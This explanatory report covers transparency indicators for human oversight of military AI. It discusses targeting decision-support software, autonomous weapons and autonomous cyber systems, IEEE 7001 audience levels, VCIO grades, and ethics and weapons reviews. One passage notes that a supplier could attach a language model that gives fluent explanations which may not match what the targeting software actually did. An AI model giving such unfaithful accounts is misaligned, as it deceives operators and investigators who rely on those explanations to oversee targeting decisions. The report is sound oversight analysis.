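# Transparency indicators for overseeing military AI and autonomous cyber systems

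## What transparency means in military AI and how an indicator measures it

Transparency in military artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which a given audience can find out what a system does, why it does it, and how its makers built and tested it. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists recruitment, logistics, surveillance and targeting among the current military uses of AI. People who review such systems have to establish how much the officers in charge of them know. For example, software might propose a target to an officer based on drone footage from this morning, or on a phone number that changed hands last month. Her approval is worth little if the two look the same on her screen.

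That question comes up in an ethics review, a structured assessment of whether the use of a system is acceptable and on what conditions, and in the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. A transparency indicator is an observable or measurable sign that helps to answer the question, together with a stated way of checking the sign. Engineers, defence ministries, arms-control specialists and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) have proposed such indicators separately, for different purposes, and they often mean different things by "transparency".

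### The systems, and where the person stands

After someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A decision-support system, such as the targeting software above, recommends, ranks or filters options while a person formally decides. An autonomous cyber system chooses and carries out defensive or offensive actions on computer networks without anyone approving each step. It might cut an infected machine off from the network, or move from one compromised server to the next.

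Discussions of all three usually describe a person as in, on or outside "the loop". A person in the loop must approve an action before it happens. A person on the loop watches the system act and can step in. When people are outside the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. Decision support puts a person in the loop by definition. An autonomous cyber system leaves a person on the loop at best, so a reviewer looks more closely at the authorised scope, meaning the targets, networks, actions and times that a responsible person has permitted in advance.

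These labels describe a procedure and don't specify what the person knows. Human-factors researchers call an operator "out of the loop" when she has lost track of what the automation is doing and copes badly when she has to take over. This can happen even to an officer whom the procedure formally places in the loop. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on people working with AI in military operations, cites a review of 15 studies that found significant support for transparency as a remedy for this problem.

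### Transparent to whom, about what, and when

Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, which is what an armed force's own operators and commanders can know about a system, from external transparency, which is what other states, legislatures and the public can know. Governments that talk about transparent military AI mostly mean the internal kind. For example, the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 54 states had endorsed when Marijan wrote, calls for methods, data sources and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". The clause does not provide for disclosure to other states or to legislatures.

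An armed force can have either kind of transparency without the other. It might understand its system thoroughly and publish nothing about it, or publish an impressive policy and field a system that its own crews don't understand. The two can also overlap. In 2015 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute suggested that states exchange information on their procedures for deploying weapons and on the degree of human control in their systems. This would give outsiders evidence of internal arrangements, as far as secrecy allows.

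Transparency can apply to a machine or to the work that went into it. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, call these transparency of product and transparency of process. Process transparency covers the human side of research and development, such as who sat on the ethics board and how the organisation assessed the risks. They advise scepticism towards any organisation that claims to be ethical without publishing its ethics board's membership and terms of reference, along with evidence of good practice. Product transparency varies with the audience, since an accident investigator needs different information from an operator. The engineering standard IEEE 7001 builds on this idea by defining separate levels of transparency for different groups.

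A reviewer who can check only the features of a system or only the process behind it has to accept a trade-off. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), written by an interdisciplinary team under the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, holds that features of the system are easier to verify and to compare across products. Requirements on the process cope better with disputed values and changing contexts, but they invite "fig leaf behaviour" from vendors with large compliance departments and move sensitive decisions into committees that outsiders cannot see. The report recommends using both, though it was written with civilian products in mind. Defence research is already closed to outsiders, so fig leaf behaviour is probably a greater concern there.

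The National Academies divide the transparency an operator needs into two parts, which differ in timing. Display transparency gives her a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, as part of her situation awareness, which is her grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will come next. Explainability provides, in retrospect, the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. For the officer with the proposed target, display transparency would mean seeing the source, its age and the system's confidence as she decides. Explainability would mean that she, or an investigator a month later, could get an account of why the software ranked this building above the one next door.

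Confidence is less simple to display than it sounds, because a single percentage can hide several doubts. The committee describes a model with four levels of uncertainty, and the target case has room for all of them:

- The data may be old, missing or contradictory.
- The algorithm may have put the data together wrongly and taken a civilian lorry for a launcher.
- The projection may fail, because the lorry will have moved before anything reaches it.
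- The chosen action may not bring about the result that the commander wants.

A screen that reads "87 per cent" does not tell the officer which of these the number covers.

The committee thinks that operators under time pressure will base their decisions mainly on the display, while explanations will mostly improve their mental model (their understanding of how the system behaves) for the next occasion. Explanations may also inform the current decision when there is time to read them. The committee reports a contrary argument about the display from the researcher Miller, who holds that people in demanding military settings are too overloaded to evaluate an AI system at all, so transparency has to come before the operation, in training and briefings, or after it, in debriefings. The committee left the question open as a research need. If Miller is right, a reviewer would need to examine the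 training, briefings and debriefings rather than only the screen.

How much a commander has to understand is also disputed. Marijan reports Nathan Gabriel Wood's view that explainability helps designers and troubleshooters more than the people who deploy a system. For Wood, it is enough that a commander knows when the system will and will not function correctly, and acts on that knowledge. Marijan also quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes content with "traceability, not explainability". He wanted to understand and monitor the critical parts of the process without knowing what every "neuron" was doing. In the stricter sense, traceability is the capacity to reconstruct from records how a system was built and how an action came about. Marijan objects that investigators of a suspected war crime need some explanation to establish whether the machine malfunctioned or a person chose badly.

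Wood and Marijan disagree less than it seems, because Wood is discussing a commander before and during an operation and Marijan an investigator afterwards. Wood also does not reject transparency itself, since he asks for predictability and the National Academies define transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system". Arthur Holland Michel, whom Marijan also discusses, wants both qualities. He prefers "understandability" to "explainability" because it includes the human's capacity to understand, so a technically faultless explanation fails if the sergeant who needs it cannot follow it.

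### From a principle to an observation

Many sets of AI principles already exist. Winfield and Jirotka cite a count of ten sets of principles for robots and AI by December 2017, seven of them from that year. By 2020 the AI Ethics Impact Group put the number of AI ethics guidelines at well over a hundred. The US Department of Defense adopted five principles of its own in February 2020, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

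An engineer cannot tell from a word like "traceable" what to build, nor can a reviewer tell what to examine. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, made this complaint about the five principles in 2022. It urged the department to borrow most of its definitions from a draft by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but to keep "responsible" and "traceable" as specifically military terms. Even careful writers define terms differently. In the NIST draft, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying an algorithm's operation, and interpretability the meaning of its output. For Marijan, interpretability includes how the model functions and the reasoning behind its decisions, so two reviewers testing for "interpretability" could run quite different tests.

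The AI Ethics Impact Group proposes a four-level model called VCIO, for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is the principle itself, and criteria specify when a system fulfils it. HLRS, the high-performance computing centre in Stuttgart, points out in its account of the model that this fulfilment cannot be observed directly. The group therefore adds indicators, which express the degree of fulfilment, and observables, which can be measured.

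In the officer's case, the principle is transparency. A criterion might be that an officer who decides on a proposed target can tell what the proposal is based on. Wording it this way means choosing one audience and one moment, and leaving out the public. An indicator could be the share of proposals for which officers, using their normal screen and in their normal time, correctly name the main sources and say how old they are. The observation comes from a trial in which, say, officers do this for 31 of 40 proposals.

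The group's framework describes systems and deliberately leaves regulators and users to decide whether 31 out of 40 is good enough. A reviewer who doesn't separate description from judgment will end up relying on a pass mark hidden in the test, usually one that the test's designer chose.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a similar scheme, drawn from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure contested concepts such as democracy or ideology. They adapt a framework by Adcock and Collier that runs from a background concept, with all the meanings people attach to it, to a "systematized" concept with an explicit definition, then to measurement instruments and finally to the measurements. In this version, indicators belong to the definition, and the procedure for scoring them comes afterwards. Because the two are separate, a military lawyer who knows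 nothing about test design can still object that the indicator above ignores who collected the intelligence. If only the finished test exists, she has to work out such choices from it.

Wallach and colleagues also require a rule for combining indicators. Their own example measures how much a language model's output demeans social groups by counting certain linguistic patterns and adding up the counts. Adding seems a poor rule for oversight. A system with full marks for documentation and none for the officer's understanding of her sources would be rated half transparent, even though she would still be approving targets blind.

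Sometimes a principle is set out in high-level guidance but not turned into specific requirements. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows a scenario in which a targeting programme goes through the Pentagon's pathway for buying software. It found extensive high-level guidance on responsible AI, but no dedicated document or standard decision criterion for human oversight. It also found no fixed mechanism in the pathway's governing instruction to verify, before the programme leaves its planning phase, that meaningful oversight is technically possible. The programme manager in the scenario is therefore subject to the principle, but there is no set point at which anyone checks whether he has met it. The paper rated the coverage "Partial".

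### Validity and reliability

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, calls a measurement valid when its scores accurately reflect the defined concept, and defines measurement error as the distance between the two. The officer's case shows how easily an indicator can produce such error. Instead of running the trial, a reviewer could spend five minutes checking whether the screen lists the sources, but this check would give full marks to a list in small grey type that no officer has ever read.

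*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, sets out several kinds of evidence for an evaluator to look for. The first is content validity, which is whether the measure covers the whole concept or only the part that is easy to measure. The list on the screen does badly on this test. Criterion validity is whether the score correlates with an independent sign of what it is meant to measure. If officers who score well on naming sources also catch more of the faulty proposals that testers plant among the good ones, that result supports the indicator. The score should also agree with related measures and stay independent of unrelated ones. A questionnaire on how well officers feel they understand the system could fail the test of independence if the answers went up whenever a designer made the interface more pleasant.

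Wallach and colleagues insist that a measure with enough support in one context may fail in another, so evaluators have to re-examine its validity each time they move it. Marijan argues that the systems themselves also need re-examining, giving the example of reconnaissance software that performs well in Ukraine and is then used in a desert. The indicator would have to be re-examined there too. Similarly, a trial with rested officers in a quiet room provides little evidence of how well the indicator works when officers are reviewing their fortieth proposal of a night shift.

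Wallach and colleagues note that, for abstract concepts, evaluators have no directly observable and generally agreed score to compare their measurements with. In a trial, planted errors give testers a known right answer. Once the system is used in a war, though, nobody may ever learn whether a given proposal was sound, which leaves little to check the indicator against.

Reliability is consistency. One form is agreement between assessors, where two people who examine the same system give it the same score. Another, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* uses, is test-retest reliability, where a repeated test gives the same result. Raw agreement between assessors can make an indicator look more reliable than it is. Suppose two assessors each answer "yes" at random for nine systems in ten. They will still agree on 82 per cent of the systems on average (0.9 × 0.9 for a shared yes, plus 0.1 × 0.1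 for a shared no), so an observed agreement of 85 per cent is barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

An indicator can be reliable without being valid. Any two assessors will agree that a screen displays a list of sources, but the list doesn't show that officers understand the system. Interviewing officers to judge their understanding is a more direct measure, though assessors will probably disagree more about the results. Reviewers under pressure to produce defensible numbers therefore have a reason to prefer checking for the list. Suppliers do too, because a fixed feature is easy to build and certify, and Marijan warns that developers can game the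 self-certification that vendors are likely to offer.

### Why transparency is a condition of oversight and not the same thing

Human oversight is the ability of responsible people to understand a system, to direct, correct and stop it, and to answer for its use. Transparency helps them understand the system, and the other abilities depend on that understanding. An officer who knows nothing about a system can still switch it off, but she cannot oversee it because she cannot tell when it should be stopped.

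It is easy to confuse transparency with oversight. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), a civilian study in which workshop participants helped draw up a catalogue of 20 transparency indicators for medical AI, includes "human review of decision" among them. Eighty-four per cent of participants rated it essential, compared with 68 per cent for the model's confidence level. Human review is a sensible thing to want from a hospital, but it is a form of oversight. Researchers cannot use a catalogue that counts it as transparency to test whether transparency leads to oversight, because the measure already includes part of the result.

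The argument for keeping them apart comes from Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's 2018 paper on the limits of the transparency ideal, which Marijan quotes at length. They observe that transparency assumes some people are interested in oversight and able to provide it. A model of accountability should therefore ask whether those people have the "motivations, skills, and associations" that the task requires. Ananny and Crawford would look across a system, at the people and machines connected to it, as well as inside it. *Transparent to whom* similarly argues that nobody can hold algorithms in organisations accountable without a critical audience.

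Each of the three items can be lacking in an armed force even when the screen is clear. Skill is the one that training can supply, and Marijan wants that training to cover how a system's presentation nudges operators towards a conclusion. Motive is harder to instil. Marijan notes that military hierarchy can discourage people from questioning automated systems, and Wood fears that an explanation may itself weaken the motive by giving users a first impression that the system is unlikely to err. "Associations" is the vaguest of the three, but in a chain of command it must largely mean whether the person who notices a fault has the power to act on it or can reach someone who will.

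Research on oversight outside the military suggests the same. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) summarises a proposal that groups the conditions for effective oversight under the system's technical design, the overseer's characteristics and the circumstances in which she works. Transparency indicators mostly concern the design. Suppose the officer's screen states plainly that the proposal rests on a phone number last verified five weeks ago, and she reads and understands this. She scores full marks on the indicator from the trial, even if she has only twenty seconds, a commander who wants the list cleared by morning, and no authority to send a proposal back for checking.

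## Graded levels of transparency for different audiences

The trial with 40 proposals measures transparency for one audience, the officers who decide on targets. An investigator working out a month later why the software chose a particular building needs records, and good trial results don't guarantee that any exist. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), deals with this by scoring a system separately for each audience. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft version, which they believe is the first attempt at a transparency standard. Alan Winfield chairs the working group behind the standard, so the paper also argues for it.

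The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and meaningful to the recipient. The draft uses "explainability" to mean transparency that non-experts can use, whereas the National Academies use it to mean reasons given after the event. A supplier could therefore claim explainability under the standard on the basis of a good manual.

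### The audiences and their levels

The draft distinguishes five audiences: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each has its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5, for the most that designers can achieve. Every level from 1 up is a requirement stated in words, and the assessor only has to determine whether the system demonstrably meets it.

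The working group had to decide how hard to make the scale. It could have written the levels so that most good systems of the day scored highly. It chose instead to put level 1 at what one would expect of a well-designed system and to set the higher levels beyond normal practice, in some cases relying on techniques that were still under research. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots:

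| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log records sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements, with dates and times |
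| 3 | The robot explains its previous action when the user asks why | The log follows an open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | The robot answers questions of the form "what would you do if …?" | The log also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | The draft leaves this level undefined | The designers also supply tools for visualising the log |

At level 3, the officer with the proposed target could ask why the software picked this building and get an answer. At level 4, she could also ask whether it would still pick the building without the phone number. An investigator with a level 2 log could see that the phone record arrived at 9.14 and that the officer approved the strike at 9.16. A level 3 log would also show that the software had ranked the building above the one next door, and a level 4 log would include the reason for that ranking.

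The investigators' levels are cumulative from level 2 upwards, so a level 4 log contains everything that levels 2 and 3 require. The users' levels are not cumulative, because a designer may supply the simulation instead of the manual, or build the "what if" function without the "why" function. A reviewer therefore can't be sure which features a system has from its user level alone, so it is safer to list them all.

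For the public, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as a machine, and the next levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Certifiers start with documents that show how the maker tested the system. At higher levels they may need the source code, the materials to repeat the tests and, for a system that learns, details of what its training data contains and where it came from. For lawyers, the levels mostly concern the company. The paper's examples start with certified quality management at level 1, followed by an ethical risk assessment and ethical governance processes, and end with complete audit trails of all three at level 4.

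A system complies with the draft standard if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so an adequate manual alone would make a robot compliant. Winfield and colleagues accept that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and they want suppliers to state the level reached for every audience, with evidence. Without that information, a defence buyer learns very little from a brochure that describes a system as "compliant with IEEE 7001".

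### Assessing an existing system and specifying a new one

The standard has two procedures. A System Transparency Assessment examines an existing system, while a System Transparency Specification sets requirements for a system before or during its design. Both record a level for each of the five audiences, with the assessment adding the evidence for that level and the specification adding the reason for requiring it.

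Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the assessment on RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with a chatbot, an internet connection and cameras for eyes. An earlier ethical risk assessment had found that the bear kept no log of events, which made it almost impossible to investigate an accident, and had recommended a recorder. The transparency assessment assumes that the maker has fitted one. It gives the bear these levels:

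- Users get levels 1 and 2, because parents receive a manual that covers risks such as addiction and over-trust, and families can use an interactive guide online.
- The public gets level 1, because the bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes.
- Certifiers get level 2, on the strength of a toy-safety certificate and descriptions of how the maker validated the system.
- Investigators get level 2, for the new log.
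- Lawyers get level 2, because they can obtain the ethical risk assessment.

Without the recorder, the investigators' score would presumably have been 0, however good the manual was.

In the specification example, nextVac, a fictional maker of household vacuum robots, wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. After visiting some of them, the company requires levels 1 and 2 for users and for the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. To meet the certifiers' level, it must provide a simulation of the robot. The company then drafts a product design, assesses it for ethical risks under the British standard BS 8611, and repeats the process until the product is feasible and meets the requirements.

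The company also has to justify not providing a higher level of transparency. It argues that users don't need the "why" and "what if" functions because the robot has only a few behaviours and will signal them with lights and sounds. It also argues that investigators don't need a record of the robot's reasons because it has few behaviours and does not learn. Neither argument would work for a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) that recognises vehicles with a trained model and chooses among them. To stop at level 3 for investigators, its maker would have to write down a different justification that a reviewer could challenge. A specification would also bring this argument forward to the planning phase, where the study of Pentagon software acquisition found no fixed check on whether oversight was technically possible.

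The examples illustrate the procedures but do not test them. Winfield and colleagues invented both products and scored them themselves, and they report no trial in which independent assessors scored the same system. Assessors should agree easily on whether a manual exists, but they are more likely to disagree about whether a log contains "the reasons" for a decision, especially one made by a neural network. Winfield and colleagues list such networks among the main difficulties they faced in drafting. They also report that the group disagreed over whether a system should supply a plain log or an interpretation of it, since an interpretation generated by the system may introduce new errors.

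### Whether the standard covers military and software systems

The scope of the published standard, reproduced in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, covers all autonomous systems, physical or not, including automated vehicles, care robots, chatbots and software that recommends medical diagnoses. It also covers safety-critical systems and machine learning, including the training data. It neither mentions nor excludes military systems. The draft lists drones among its examples, and its definition of an autonomous system allows for varying degrees of human intervention, so decision support for targeting would qualify, as would autonomous cyber systems. The scope lists unauthorised access to confidential data as a harm, and gaining such access is often the purpose of an offensive cyber tool.

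The standard covers how the subsystems within a single system interact, but not the transparency of one system to another. If a defensive program on a military network takes instructions from another supplier's program, the standard does not cover the exchange between them unless the reviewer treats the two as one system.

The public's scale is also poorly suited to military use. Reconnaissance drones over enemy territory and programs inside an adversary's server will not identify themselves as autonomous. Winfield and colleagues recognise that transparency can conflict with security, where "lack of transparency is often a first line of defence". A reviewer could set the public's requirement at 0 for such a system and record the reason. The other four scores would still describe internal transparency if the certifiers, investigators and lawyers have clearance to see the material.

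According to IEEE (2022), the standard was approved in December 2021, published in March 2022 and remains active, with no revision under way. Winfield and colleagues had hoped it would lead to standards for particular fields, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, but IEEE lists no further projects from the working group. There also seems to be no published assessment of a military system against the standard. The OECD's catalogue has no use cases for it, civilian or military. Users have to submit these, so their absence is only weak evidence that nobody has applied the standard, and a defence ministry that had applied it might well keep the results secret.

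IEEE's separate white paper on AI and autonomy in defence systems takes a different approach, following the decisions people make over a system's life (IEEE, 2024). Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) build on it in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, a note for an international commission on military AI. They argue that reviewers should assess each autonomous capability, such as navigation or facial recognition, because a label like "autonomous weapon" covers too many different things. Developers would keep a database for every system that lists each capability's intended uses, programming techniques, components and known risks, and what people should watch for at each stage from design to deployment.

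Giving a whole weapon one transparency level per audience can hide differences between its functions. A drone might log every detail of its navigation but nothing about how it recognised a face. An assessor who gave it a single level for investigators would have to choose which function to base that level on.

### Letter grades under the VCIO method

Unlike IEEE 7001, which starts from audiences, the VCIO method (values, criteria, indicators, observables) starts from values. In 2020 the AI Ethics Impact Group proposed showing the results on a label like a refrigerator's energy label, with a letter for each of six values, including transparency. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, developed the idea into a detailed specification for VDE, with grades from A (best) to G. The specification rates transparency on four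 criteria: documentation of the data, documentation of the system's operation, intelligibility, and access for people other than the relevant authorities.

Each criterion has several indicators, and the specification describes what earns each grade. On the explainability indicator, a system gets an A if an interface gives details of the decision-making process and people can follow the system's entire logic. It gets a B if they can follow only the reasons for particular outputs, a D if only experts can interpret it and only afterwards, and a G if nobody knows how to interpret it. This scale is finer than the yes-or-no test in IEEE 7001.

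The VCIO specification addresses different audiences through individual indicators, such as whether the interface adequately informs users and whether explanations adequately inform the people the system affects. It places much of what IEEE 7001 provides for investigators under a separate value, accountability, which includes whether anyone has documented both the system's proposal and the human decision. A reviewer who looked only at the transparency grade would miss this. Secrecy would also lower that grade, because systems score highest on the access criterion when outside researchers, watchdogs and courts can examine them. A classified system would score poorly on this criterion even if its crew understood it perfectly.

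To decide what grades a particular use requires, the AI Ethics Impact Group sorts applications into five classes by the harm they could do and by how much the people affected depend on the decision. A regulator might, for example, demand at least a B for every value in class 2. The group would allow no machine learning in class 4 applications, such as autonomous weapons, whatever their transparency grade. It does not classify decision support for targeting, but class 3 includes systems that could do very great damage or that operate without the knowledge of the people affected, and targeting software does both. In that class, the group would permit only decisions that humans can understand.

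Engineers are now combining some of these approaches. The IEEE Standards Association has announced a joint specification that draws on VDE's document and IEEE's certification scheme, CertifAIEd. In April 2026, a separate IEEE working group approved the first draft of a standard for scoring AI trustworthiness. According to its scope, the scores should account for how the underlying principles depend on one another, which a simple average cannot do.

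### Why levels should not be averaged

In this invented example, a reviewer examines a drone that finds vehicles and proposes them as targets. The defence ministry has decided what level each audience needs, and an assessor has found what level the drone reaches. The example assumes that someone has defined a level 5 for users and that the drone has all the users' features at the lower levels.

| Audience | Level needed | Level reached | Difference |
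|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| General public | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Certifiers | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Investigators | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Lawyers | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **0** |

Judged by the averages, the drone is exactly as transparent as it needs to be. Suppose, however, that it proposes a lorry as a target, the crew approves the strike, and the lorry turns out to have been carrying families. Investigators can play back a recording of the scene. They have no log of the crew's commands or of how and why the software classified the lorry as it did. The crew could have requested an explanation from the drone at the time, but a level 1 recorder is not required to save it.

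The first problem with the average is that the levels are ordinal, so their numbers give an order but no distances. Nobody has shown that the step from a manual to an interactive manual is as large as the step from logging decisions to logging the reasons for them. The working group could have numbered the same six levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 without changing any requirement. The drone would then average 4 against a required 3 and pass. With the numbers 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, it would average 4.2 against a required 4.6 and fail. The drone's records have the same gap under either numbering, because the investigators need a log that includes reasons and have only a video.

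Averaging scores across audiences would be misleading even with better numbers, because more transparency for one audience does not make up for too little for another. Winfield and colleagues treat the audiences' requirements as independent, and the drone's excellent crew display cannot replace the records missing from its log. The AI Ethics Impact Group makes a similar argument about indicators. It contrasts school marks, where a B in one test makes up for a D in another, with water quality, where too much phosphate lowers the rating whatever the salt level. The group regards its indicators as necessary conditions, so a high score on one cannot offset a low score on another. For example, if a developer checks a system for bias but does nothing about the bias it finds, the effect is the same as if nobody had checked. The group therefore recommends minimum requirements for each grade.

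Two years later, VDE's specification went back to averages. It converts the letters into scores from 0 for an A to 6 for a G, takes the rounded average of the indicators within each criterion, and then averages the criteria. Under this method, a system that nobody can interpret could still get a C for transparency. If it had an A for both kinds of documentation and for access, and a G for intelligibility, it would score 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, which rounds up to 2, a C.

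As a partial safeguard, the specification marks some indicators as "negative anchors", and a G on one of these fails the whole criterion. However, none of the transparency indicators is marked this way, and a failed criterion still counts toward the average for the value. Hauschke and Hildebrandt apply a stricter rule to systems with several models or data sets, grading each indicator by the worst of them. That rule would suit the drone that logs its navigation but not its facial recognition.

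A separate minimum for each audience avoids both problems, because it relies only on the order of the levels and doesn't let a surplus for one audience offset a shortfall for another. The drone meets four of its five requirements and fails the one for investigators. The reviewer can tell the supplier that the drone needs a time-stamped log, in a standard format, of its decisions and the reasons for them. The minimums have to differ between audiences, because a uniform minimum of 3 would also fail the drone on its score for the public, who need only level 1. For users, the minimum should be a list of features, since a system at a higher level may lack the features of lower ones.

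Minimums also have drawbacks. The AI Ethics Impact Group admits that they give a supplier little reason to do better than the grade requires, and suggests adding a plus sign to the grade when some indicators exceed it. A pass-or-fail verdict also treats a near miss like a large gap, which is a reason to publish the levels next to it. More seriously, somebody has to choose the minimums, and the same drone would have passed if the ministry had set the investigators' level at 1. Marijan considers militaries more likely to adopt voluntary measures that give operators a general understanding of a system than to deal fully with accountability, so a low requirement for investigators is a realistic risk. Setting the levels and the reasons for them in a specification, before anyone knows the drone's score, makes it harder to adjust the levels to fit the result.

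### Features, understanding and building to the scale

A level records that a system has a feature, but finding out whether that feature helps anyone understand the system requires tests with operators. The definition in the draft standard does require information in a meaningful form, but an assessor can confirm that a manual exists without checking whether its readers understand it. Higher levels on the users' scale may not even bring more understanding, since a sergeant may learn more from a clear manual than from a confusing simulation. Winfield and colleagues themselves cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model, so a system could rise to level 3 and leave its users more prone to over-reliance.

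Other methods have the same weakness. In *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Karanxha and Ofem (2025) reviewed 28 studies that propose or apply ways of evaluating transparency, few of them in defence. Checklists were the most common form, used in nine of the studies. They observe that scoring methods from software engineering rate a project's internal documents but rarely check whether the information reaches people in a clear, timely and usable form. The VDE specification goes somewhat further by giving its best interface grades to designs that draw on user feedback, for instance through testing, but it doesn't set a result that users must achieve in the test.

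A further problem is that publishing the scale lets suppliers look for the cheapest feature that qualifies for each level. In 2021 a function that answered "why did you just do that?" was beyond the state of the art in robotics. Today a supplier could connect a language model to the officer's screen and have it produce fluent answers, whether or not they match what the targeting software did. Answers that did not match would break the draft's requirement of honesty, but an assessor who only pressed the button would not notice. Averaging makes this worse, because the supplier of the invented drone could raise its score with an impressive display for the crew, which buyers see at every demonstration, and save money on a log that people open only after something goes wrong.

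Winfield and colleagues concede part of this. They write that the group sometimes found it hard to foresee why an audience would want transparency, which made it hard to decide what to require. They also accept that several of the higher levels depend on techniques that were not ready. But they argue that an assessment is still worth having, particularly when it exposes gaps in a system that learns. A buyer who sees a rating of 1 for investigators can ask for a better log or buy something else. Without the standard, the buyer might have only the supplier's assurance that the system is transparent.

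Building to the scale also has some benefit. A supplier who fits a data log only to reach level 2 has still fitted a data log, and if it works and nobody has tampered with it, it gives investigators most of what they need. The objection to building to the scale is much stronger for users, since an explanation is of little use to an officer who can't follow it or who trusts it too much. A reviewer could reasonably accept the investigators' level once someone has extracted a log from the system and read it. The users' level needs a second figure beside it. For the officer's software, the entry might read "level 3; officers named the sources and their age for 31 of 40 proposals".

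## What ethics and weapons reviews ask for before a system is fielded

An entry such as "level 3; 31 of 40 proposals" has an effect only if someone must produce it before the software enters service and someone with authority must read it. Both can be required as part of a legal or ethics review. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must conduct a legal review of every new weapon, and a defence ministry can add an ethics review.

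### The legal question and the ethical one

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but runs a national weapons review. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes military lawyers from the different services working with a Law of War Working Group in the Department of Defense. They mainly check whether the weapon complies with the law of armed conflict. If it does not, the reviewer can list corrective actions that would let it pass a later review. These could include transparency requirements, such as having the screen show how old each source is.

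The legal question in a weapons review is fairly narrow. *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice* (2021) cites the legal scholars Nehal Bhuta, Susanne Beck and Robin Geiss, who say a review mainly establishes whether a new weapon could be used lawfully under the existing law of armed conflict. A weapon that confuses its crew might therefore still pass if there is some lawful way to use it. Transparency matters indirectly, because a lawyer can hardly judge whether software can tell soldiers from civilians without seeing its test results and known limits.

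Weapons reviews also focus on the use of force, while many new systems support and advise people. The officer's targeting software never fires anything, so its supplier could argue that it is not a weapon and needs no review, even though it determines which buildings the officer looks at.

Christen, Burri and colleagues (2017) designed the ethics schema in *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* to supplement the weapons review. They write that a legal analysis has to end in a clear statement on whether a weapon is acceptable, whereas their schema produces a list of concerns. Anyone who wants to deploy the system despite those concerns has to justify doing so.

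### The closest thing to a common list

We know of no published list of transparency indicators that covers the ethics review of both autonomous weapons and autonomous cyber systems. Medicine is further ahead. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, participants narrowed 26 candidate indicators to 18, then put back two subjects that kept coming up. The project also matched each indicator to outside frameworks such as the EU AI Act, so a hospital can see where two sets of rules have the same requirement.

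The schema by Christen and colleagues is the nearest equivalent in defence, but it leaves out cyber systems. The Swiss defence department's technology centre, armasuisse, funded it to help with procurement and international talks on autonomous weapons. The team drew on the literature, 21 interviews with experts and a two-day workshop.

An evaluator first checks whether the robot is autonomous enough to need the schema. She rates it low, medium or high on its energy supply, independence from human control, interaction with its surroundings, learning and mobility. A single "high" brings it into scope. She then establishes whether its designers intended it to harm people or destroy objects. An unarmed robot faces 29 criteria and an armed one faces 8 more. For each criterion she gives a weight and a colour: green, amber, red, or grey if the criterion does not apply. These are the criteria that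 bear most directly on transparency, in shortened form:

| Criterion | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour recorder | Stores the relevant data safely, with a plan for managing it | No recorder, or an insecure one |
| Training data | Available, and able to explain what the system learned | No way to reproduce the learning |
| Predictability | Behaviour has always stayed within predictions | Behaviour is hard to predict, and surprises are hard to explain |
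| Framing of decisions | Clear presentation, and operators trained to notice the framing | The system chooses targets and a person can only veto them |
| Control by the operator | She knows the system's limits and has shown that she can handle it under pressure | She may misjudge its abilities, or lacks training |
| Responsibility | Clear roles, trained people and tests with real operators | Nobody can reasonably assign responsibility for failures |
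| Targeting | Sufficiently reliable, transparent and controllable | Unreliable, opaque or uncontrollable |
| Public information | The public generally knows the system's purpose | Little or no information |

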